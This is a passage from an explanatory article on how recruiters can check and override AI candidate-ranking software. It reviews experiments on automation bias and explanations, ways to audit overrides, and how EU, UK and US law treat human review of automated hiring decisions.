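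In the first study, 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. In the second study, 71% chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles and 68% when the limit was 2, compared with 47% when they couldn't adjust them at all.

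The third study compared small adjustments with unlimited ones, after participants had already used the model and seen how far off their first forecasts were. Those who chose limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. Because participants chose their own method, these groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers randomly assigned whether the options included limited or unlimited adjustments, and participants who were offered limited adjustments did better.

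On a list of 200, a limit of 10 percentiles would let the recruiter move someone by up to 20 places. That is enough to settle a disagreement about the person in 25th place, but it would only move Ruth from 140th to 120th. The participants also knew nothing about the students that the model didn't. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that tight limits may not improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. A sensible version for hiring would cap adjustments based on a general impression but not those based on a checked fact.

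### Warnings and written reasons

Employers can also try to make people check the software's work. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard scored the applicants, and the researchers planted three errors per job. Two applicants had good scores despite lacking an essential requirement, and one had a poor score because the software hadn't recognised an academic title.

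One group read that such systems make errors and that they should check the system's assessments. A second group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would answer questions about their reasons afterwards. A third group read only an explanation of how the dashboard worked.

The warning made people check more. In the first task, those who were warned opened 15 detailed pages on average, compared with eight in the group with basic instructions. But they didn't choose significantly more of the suitable applicants in either task. Responsibility and the promised questions had no detectable effect on checking or on choices. Splitting the overall score into ratings for education, abilities and personality didn't improve choices either.

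Participants in every group picked more than four of the five right applicants on average, which left little room to improve. A study of this size could also have missed a modest benefit. People who opened more pages chose better, but perhaps only because they were more careful. The promised questions are a rough substitute for a written reason, because nobody in the experiment had to write one.

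If a written reason does help, the wording of the request may matter. Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for the result. On that evidence, a form should include the question "What did you check?" and leave out "Are you confident this is right?" It should also require a reason whenever the recruiter disagrees with the ranking, even if the recruiter then follows it. If only overrides require an explanation, a busy recruiter can avoid writing one by following the ranking.

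Kupfer and colleagues also suggest planting occasional errors in the software and pointing out the ones people miss. The suggestion has some support from experiments on industrial process control, in which people who had seen a system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. In hiring, the planted errors would have to involve invented applicants so that no real person lost an interview.

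### A second assessor

A colleague who knows neither the score nor the recruiter's opinion can judge the application again before the two discuss it. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulation study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, perhaps because everyone in a crew sees the same recommendation.

The benefit of a second assessor depends on whether they make different mistakes from the recruiter. In the 34 conflicts from the earlier example, the recruiter was right 12 times. Suppose the second assessor agrees with the recruiter in 70% of the cases where the recruiter is right and 30% of the cases where the recruiter is wrong. If the team overrides the ranking only when both agree, it makes about 8.4 good overrides and 6.6 bad ones, and its total rises from 80 correct decisions to about 82. If the second assessor has similar tastes, such as admiring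 the same university, and backs half of the recruiter's mistakes, the total falls to about 77.

The second assessor still needs the facts behind the disagreement. The recruiter should add the payroll project to Ruth's file without saying whether it supports the recruiter's judgment or the software's ranking. Otherwise the second assessor will miss it, as the software did, because it isn't in the file.

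Applicants can supply facts too, if they can challenge a rejection. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between descriptions of hiring processes. They were about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a process that included a right to appeal. How often the software made mistakes hardly changed how much they valued such safeguards, so they seem to want them for more than catching errors. The experiment didn't test whether appeals lead to better decisions.

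### Showing how the software reached its answer

*Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system by explaining its output or showing how uncertain that output is. Vendors tend to offer the second kind because software can generate an explanation for every candidate at little cost.

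In a simulated hiring task, explanations made people use their own knowledge less. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, recruited 752 people online to play hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which counted more than either of the others, and they knew the AI didn't have it. Participants recorded each decision before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their decision. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning.

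When participants had the extra rating, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without seeing its reasoning, 81.3% with the short version of the reasoning and 81.7% with the long one. The extra rating improved their accuracy by 18.2% without the reasoning, but only 16.2% with the short version and 15.0% with the long one. These losses are modest, and participants still gained a lot from this private information. When they didn't have it, the reasoning made their decisions slightly more accurate, because it encouraged them to follow the AI, which was more accurate than they were.

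Ruth's case resembles the second half of the experiment, because the recruiter has information that the software lacks. After reading a fluent explanation of why she ranks 140th, the recruiter might discount the payroll project, even if they had already recorded a favourable rating. Chen and colleagues didn't test professionals, who might be more confident in their own knowledge or more impressed by an explanation that uses the language of their field.

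Explanations probably work better when they make a mistake easy to spot. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations stopped people from accepting wrong suggestions only when checking the advice became easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A line reading "payroll experience found: 4 years", linked to the relevant part of the CV, would show the recruiter within seconds that the software had lost Ruth's longest job. Another option is to list reasons the AI might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites research outside hiring in which this reduced over-reliance more than the usual supporting explanations did.

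A range of plausible ranks, like the one Nair and colleagues calculate, would show the recruiter that a candidate ranked 140th could easily have been ranked 90th. But their study compared rankings and didn't test how recruiters use the ranges.

The table gives rough times for a vacancy with 200 applicants, at three minutes per application.

| Procedure | Tested on hiring decisions? | Extra time | How it can fail |
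|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the score | Yes, with no clear effect on accuracy | 10 hours for everyone, 3 hours for the 60 nearest the cut-off | Recruiters enter a hasty rating so that they can see the score |
| Fixed formula with the expert's rating | Yes, for formulas in general | The same, plus a study of past hires to set the weights | It ignores a rare but decisive fact |
| Limited adjustments | No, only on forecasts of test results | Very little | The limit blocks a justified large change |
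| Written reason | Only the promise of later questions, which had no effect | Perhaps two minutes per conflict | Recruiters reuse the same sentence |
| Blind second assessor | Apparently not for conflicts with a ranking | Three minutes per conflict | Both assessors share a bias |
| Explanation of the score | Yes, and it weakened the use of private information | Under a minute per candidate | A persuasive explanation hides a missing fact |
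| Warning about errors | Yes, with more checking but no better choices | A few minutes of training, plus the checking | People stop noticing it |

For most vacancies, a reasonable compromise is to have the recruiter rate the applications nearest the cut-off before seeing their scores. The team can then interview anyone above the cost threshold and keep the second assessor for disputes about offers, where mistakes are expensive and there are few applications to read.

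### Do the overrides help?

An employer needs to keep a record to know whether its overrides work. TechTarget advises employers to document what the AI highlighted, what the recruiter reviewed, any exceptions and overrides, and who made the final decision. The law may already require some of this. To learn from the record, the employer also needs the recruiter's first rating, the reason for the decision, and the cases in which the recruiter disagreed with the AI but deferred to it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, uses time-to-hire and later job performance as the outcomes in its hiring example.

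The log should also include changes to the software. Patrice Williams-Lindo, a consultant interviewed in IT Brew's *Three IT strategies for implementing AI hiring tools*, recommends recording every change to a knockout question and reviewing each question at least once a year. Without that record, someone comparing this spring's overrides with last spring's might not know that the ranking had changed.

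Suppose that 40 people got an interview because a recruiter overrode the ranking, and ten of them received an offer. The employer then has to compare that rate with the offer rate for candidates for the same jobs who ranked just inside the cut-off and were interviewed because of their ranking. Those candidates are the best match for the people who lost their interviews to the overrides. The top-ranked candidates are a poor comparison, because they would have been interviewed anyway. Interviewers shouldn't know whether a candidate was chosen by the ranking or by an override.

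Recruiters probably override the ranking for the applicants who impress them most, so even this comparison would overstate how well they judge the rest. The team can avoid this bias by drawing lots when a recruiter and the ranking disagree about a candidate whose chances are close to 17%. Interviewing and rejecting such a candidate are about equally good choices, so the team loses little by choosing at random. Few employers would hire people this way, but an interview takes only an hour or two. After a year or two, the team would have outcomes for a fair sample of disputed candidates.

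An employer can also compare the software as a whole with its recruiters, as West Monroe did in a six-month test of Gem's AI sourcing bot. The consultancy now runs similar tests twice a year, according to IT Brew, but the article relies on the firm's own account and gives no figures. In a stronger test, the employer would mix candidates from the software's list and the recruiters' list, send them to interviewers who don't know which list each came from, and follow up on those hired.

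Employers that can't run two systems side by side can sample the rejected applications. At the cybersecurity company Huntress, people check both top and low matches, according to IT Brew. If 5% of rejected applicants are suitable, the chance that a random sample of 30 contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

If 5% of the 450 unread applications in the earlier example came from suitable people, there would be about 22 of them, so finding even one in a sample is a reason to read more. A sample of 30 takes 90 minutes to read and would miss them all about one time in five, so a sample with no suitable applicants is only mildly reassuring. Reading 59 applications would raise the chance of finding at least one to 95%.

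The person reading the sample should see it mixed with shortlisted applications and without any scores. Even then, a rating of "suitable" is only the reader's opinion. Interviewing the best few applicants would give better evidence and might get some of them a job.

### Why ten hires can't grade a recruiter

The log can't reliably show which recruiters deserve more freedom when each has made only a few overrides. Suppose that 60% of an employer's hires work out, and that one recruiter has made ten hires against the ranking, of which seven worked out. A recruiter whose overrides were no better than the employer's other hires would do at least that well 38% of the time. In a team of 20 such recruiters with ten overrides each, about one would have nine or ten successes by luck alone, and the employer might promote that person for their judgment.

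The employer would need about 350 overrides and as many comparable cases to detect a difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate with reasonable reliability. No single recruiter will make that many hires soon enough to be useful. A large employer could reach that number by combining the whole team's records and grouping them by reason, such as "relevant experience missing from the CV" or "good cultural fit".

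The team can then build the reasons for overriding that turn out to work into the ranking. As Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* points out, anyone who could systematically predict when an algorithm is wrong could improve it. Candidates like Ruth would then start higher on the list, even those who never spoke to a recruiter.

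## What does the law require of the person who can overrule the system?

Few laws specify when a recruiter should override a ranking. Most place duties on the employer or the software's supplier, and under several, those duties depend on how much judgment the recruiter actually exercised. A record of overrides can become evidence if a rejected applicant complains.

An invented case shows how much the rules differ. Software marks 200 applicants for rejection. A recruiter with full authority to reverse any rejection approves the whole list in ten minutes, or three seconds per person. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study took about 20 seconds per application without AI.

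### High-risk, even with a recruiter in charge

The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted*). The worry is that such systems may repeat old patterns of discrimination.

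The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces a list such as "top 5 candidates". Recruiters can override the list, but the Commission still considers the tool high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision and could lower the ranking of women or people with disabilities.

An employer can't avoid the high-risk category by putting a recruiter in charge, because human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to the Commission's guidelines as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). But McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* adds that the human's role can help to show that the software performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished. The Commission's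 examples of exempt software include tools that schedule interviews, confirm a professional licence or organise CVs in a searchable database.

These readings could change. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the draft, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a CV sifter may take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name.

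The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved their start for hiring systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, as are new copies of the same type and model. A company that buys an unchanged 2026 ranking product in 2028 may therefore fall outside these rules. Vendors update their software often, so much will depend on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged, which would affect Ruth's hospitals if they are public bodies.

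### The power to override, and the people who hold it

Article 14 of the Act concerns the design of the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to stop the system.

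The article allows the recruiter to overrule the system but does not require it in any particular case, and it sets no minimum time for reading an application. Requiring awareness is also a modest demand, since the warned participants in the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues checked more but chose no better. For remote biometric identification, but not for hiring, the article also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

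Article 26 covers the employer, which the Act calls the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't mention time, but a regulator could reasonably ask what support a recruiter had if the employer expected 200 decisions in ten minutes. The employer must also monitor the system and tell applicants that the system is being used on them. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant, which might cover a job description that leaves out the hospitals' new payroll system.

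A separate training duty already applies to all AI systems, but the 2026 amendment softened it. Employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Article 26 also requires employers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them. A log might show 200 approvals between 9:00 and 9:10, but it probably wouldn't show the recruiter's reasons for them. An employer that wants to prove the review was careful therefore needs its own notes.

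### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

The CJEU's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, made it much harder for an employer to argue that a recruiter's final click takes the decision outside Article 22. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates credit scores, which banks use when deciding whether to lend. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

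The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court was also concerned that people could lose their right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision if the law treated the score as mere preparation. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects applicants even if they don't know about it.

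The case was about credit, but a vendor that scores applicants for an employer is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If the employer runs the software itself, the main issue is whether the recruiter contributed anything to the decision.

The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A recruiter who reads 200 CVs and agrees with the software about 195 of them produces almost the same outcomes as one who approves its ranking without reading the CVs. The careful recruiter can argue that their own reading led to the rejections. Ratings recorded before they saw the software's scores would be good evidence for that, while a low override rate alone would suggest that they relied on the software.

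Article 22 allows some automated decisions. Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis in hiring, because applicants may feel they can't refuse. Europe's data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automated sifting to reach a contract with anyone. The argument is much weaker for 200 applications, which someone could read in ten hours. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

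### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rules on automated decisions, and the changes took effect in February 2026, according to Maxwell's *You're Hired*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards" instead of a prohibition with exceptions. Software can now generally reject people, provided the employer tells them about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* explains that the rules are stricter when the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health information.

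These safeguards apply when a significant decision involves no meaningful human involvement. According to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), the ICO counts involvement as meaningful only if a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The involvement must also be active. The recruiter in the example has the authority, but approving a list every three seconds looks like the rubber-stamping that the ICO says doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

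The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most had thought their tools only supported decisions. Evidence from 30 employers can't establish how common this is, but it is consistent with Surati and colleagues' interviews, in which recruiters felt in control of applicants they never saw.

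The ICO accepts in *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) that software can help employers handle large numbers of applications consistently and quickly. Its detailed guidance is less settled than the Act, because the version published in March 2026 is a draft. Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expects the final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice.

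### New York City and California

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

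The last situation is the reverse of a recruiter overriding the score. If a manager wants to interview Ruth but company policy lets her low score block the interview, the law covers the tool. The tool may fall outside the law if the score is only a minor factor that the manager can ignore. Employers therefore have a reason to overstate how much freedom their recruiters have to ignore the score.

An employer that uses a covered tool needs an independent bias audit from the past year. It must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit uses an impact ratio, which is similar to the fairness ratio in the Jobindex study but divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Employers must publish these ratios, but the law sets no minimum. An audit of the tool also doesn't show whether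 recruiters override it even-handedly.

California has two relevant sets of rules from 2025. One set, from the state's Civil Rights Council, took effect on 1 October 2025 and applies California's discrimination law to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. The rules therefore cover the software whether or not a person reviews its output. Employers must keep the related records, including the system's data, for four years. A court can consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias.

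The state's privacy regulator takes the opposite approach. Its rules, which apply to larger businesses, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and employers already using it must comply by 1 January 2027. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, have the authority to change the decision, and analyse the output along with other relevant information.

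| Law | The recruiter's ten-minute approval | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Doesn't change the high-risk classification | The employer may have failed to provide competent, supported oversight |
| GDPR | Probably leaves the decisions solely automated | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK data protection law | Probably not meaningful involvement | Generally lawful, but applicants must get the safeguards |
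| New York City Local Law 144 | Suggests that the score decided the outcome | The employer needs an audit and must give notice |
| California civil rights rules | Irrelevant to whether the rules apply | Discrimination law applies, and the employer must keep records |
| California privacy rules, by 1 January 2027 | Almost certainly not human involvement | Duties to inform applicants and respect their rights over the technology |

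Three seconds per person is strong evidence of a rubber stamp, but an employer could have an explanation. The recruiter might have read the applications the day before, or all 200 people might lack a licence the job legally requires, which someone can confirm at a glance.

### Deferring and overriding can both discriminate

A careful review doesn't make a decision lawful if the result is discriminatory. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes a group. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary, but can still lose if it refused an equally effective alternative that would have excluded fewer people.

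A recruiter who defers to a ranking can therefore pass on a disparate impact without intending to. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it didn't repeal the statute, and applicants can still sue.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, tests whether the software's supplier can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024, the court let him pursue the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, it gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says its customers make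 the hiring decisions, so what those customers' recruiters did is an important question of fact.

Overriding the system can also create legal risk. A recruiter who excuses career gaps for women but not for men is treating applicants differently because of sex. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a case about promotions, the Supreme Court held that disparate impact law covers subjective decisions. Suppose recruiters override the ranking to advance 30 of 300 low-ranked White applicants (10%) and 5 of 150 low-ranked Black applicants (3.3%). The employer would need a better explanation for the difference than the recruiters' instinct.

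An employer can't legally discard scores just because they show a racial gap. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of two promotion exams for firefighters, which would have left no Black candidate immediately eligible for promotion. Seventeen White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. The Court held that the city had acted because of race and that fear of a lawsuit didn't excuse it. The city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact, for example because the exams weren't job-related or because it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

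Under *Ricci*, a recruiter can still interview Ruth because she once led a payroll replacement, since that reason concerns the job and the recruiter can apply it to everyone. Moving people up a finished list because of their race or sex is risky under *Ricci*, and Title VII separately forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on those grounds. A recruiter who sees that a ranking puts few women near the top should report the pattern so that the employer can investigate the tool and, if necessary, change it before the next vacancy.

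Federal rules require most private employers to keep applications and related hiring records for one year, and longer if someone files a discrimination charge. If a man ranked 120th asks why Ruth got an interview and he didn't, a note about her payroll project will help the employer only if the file also shows that the recruiter gave him a chance to mention the same experience.
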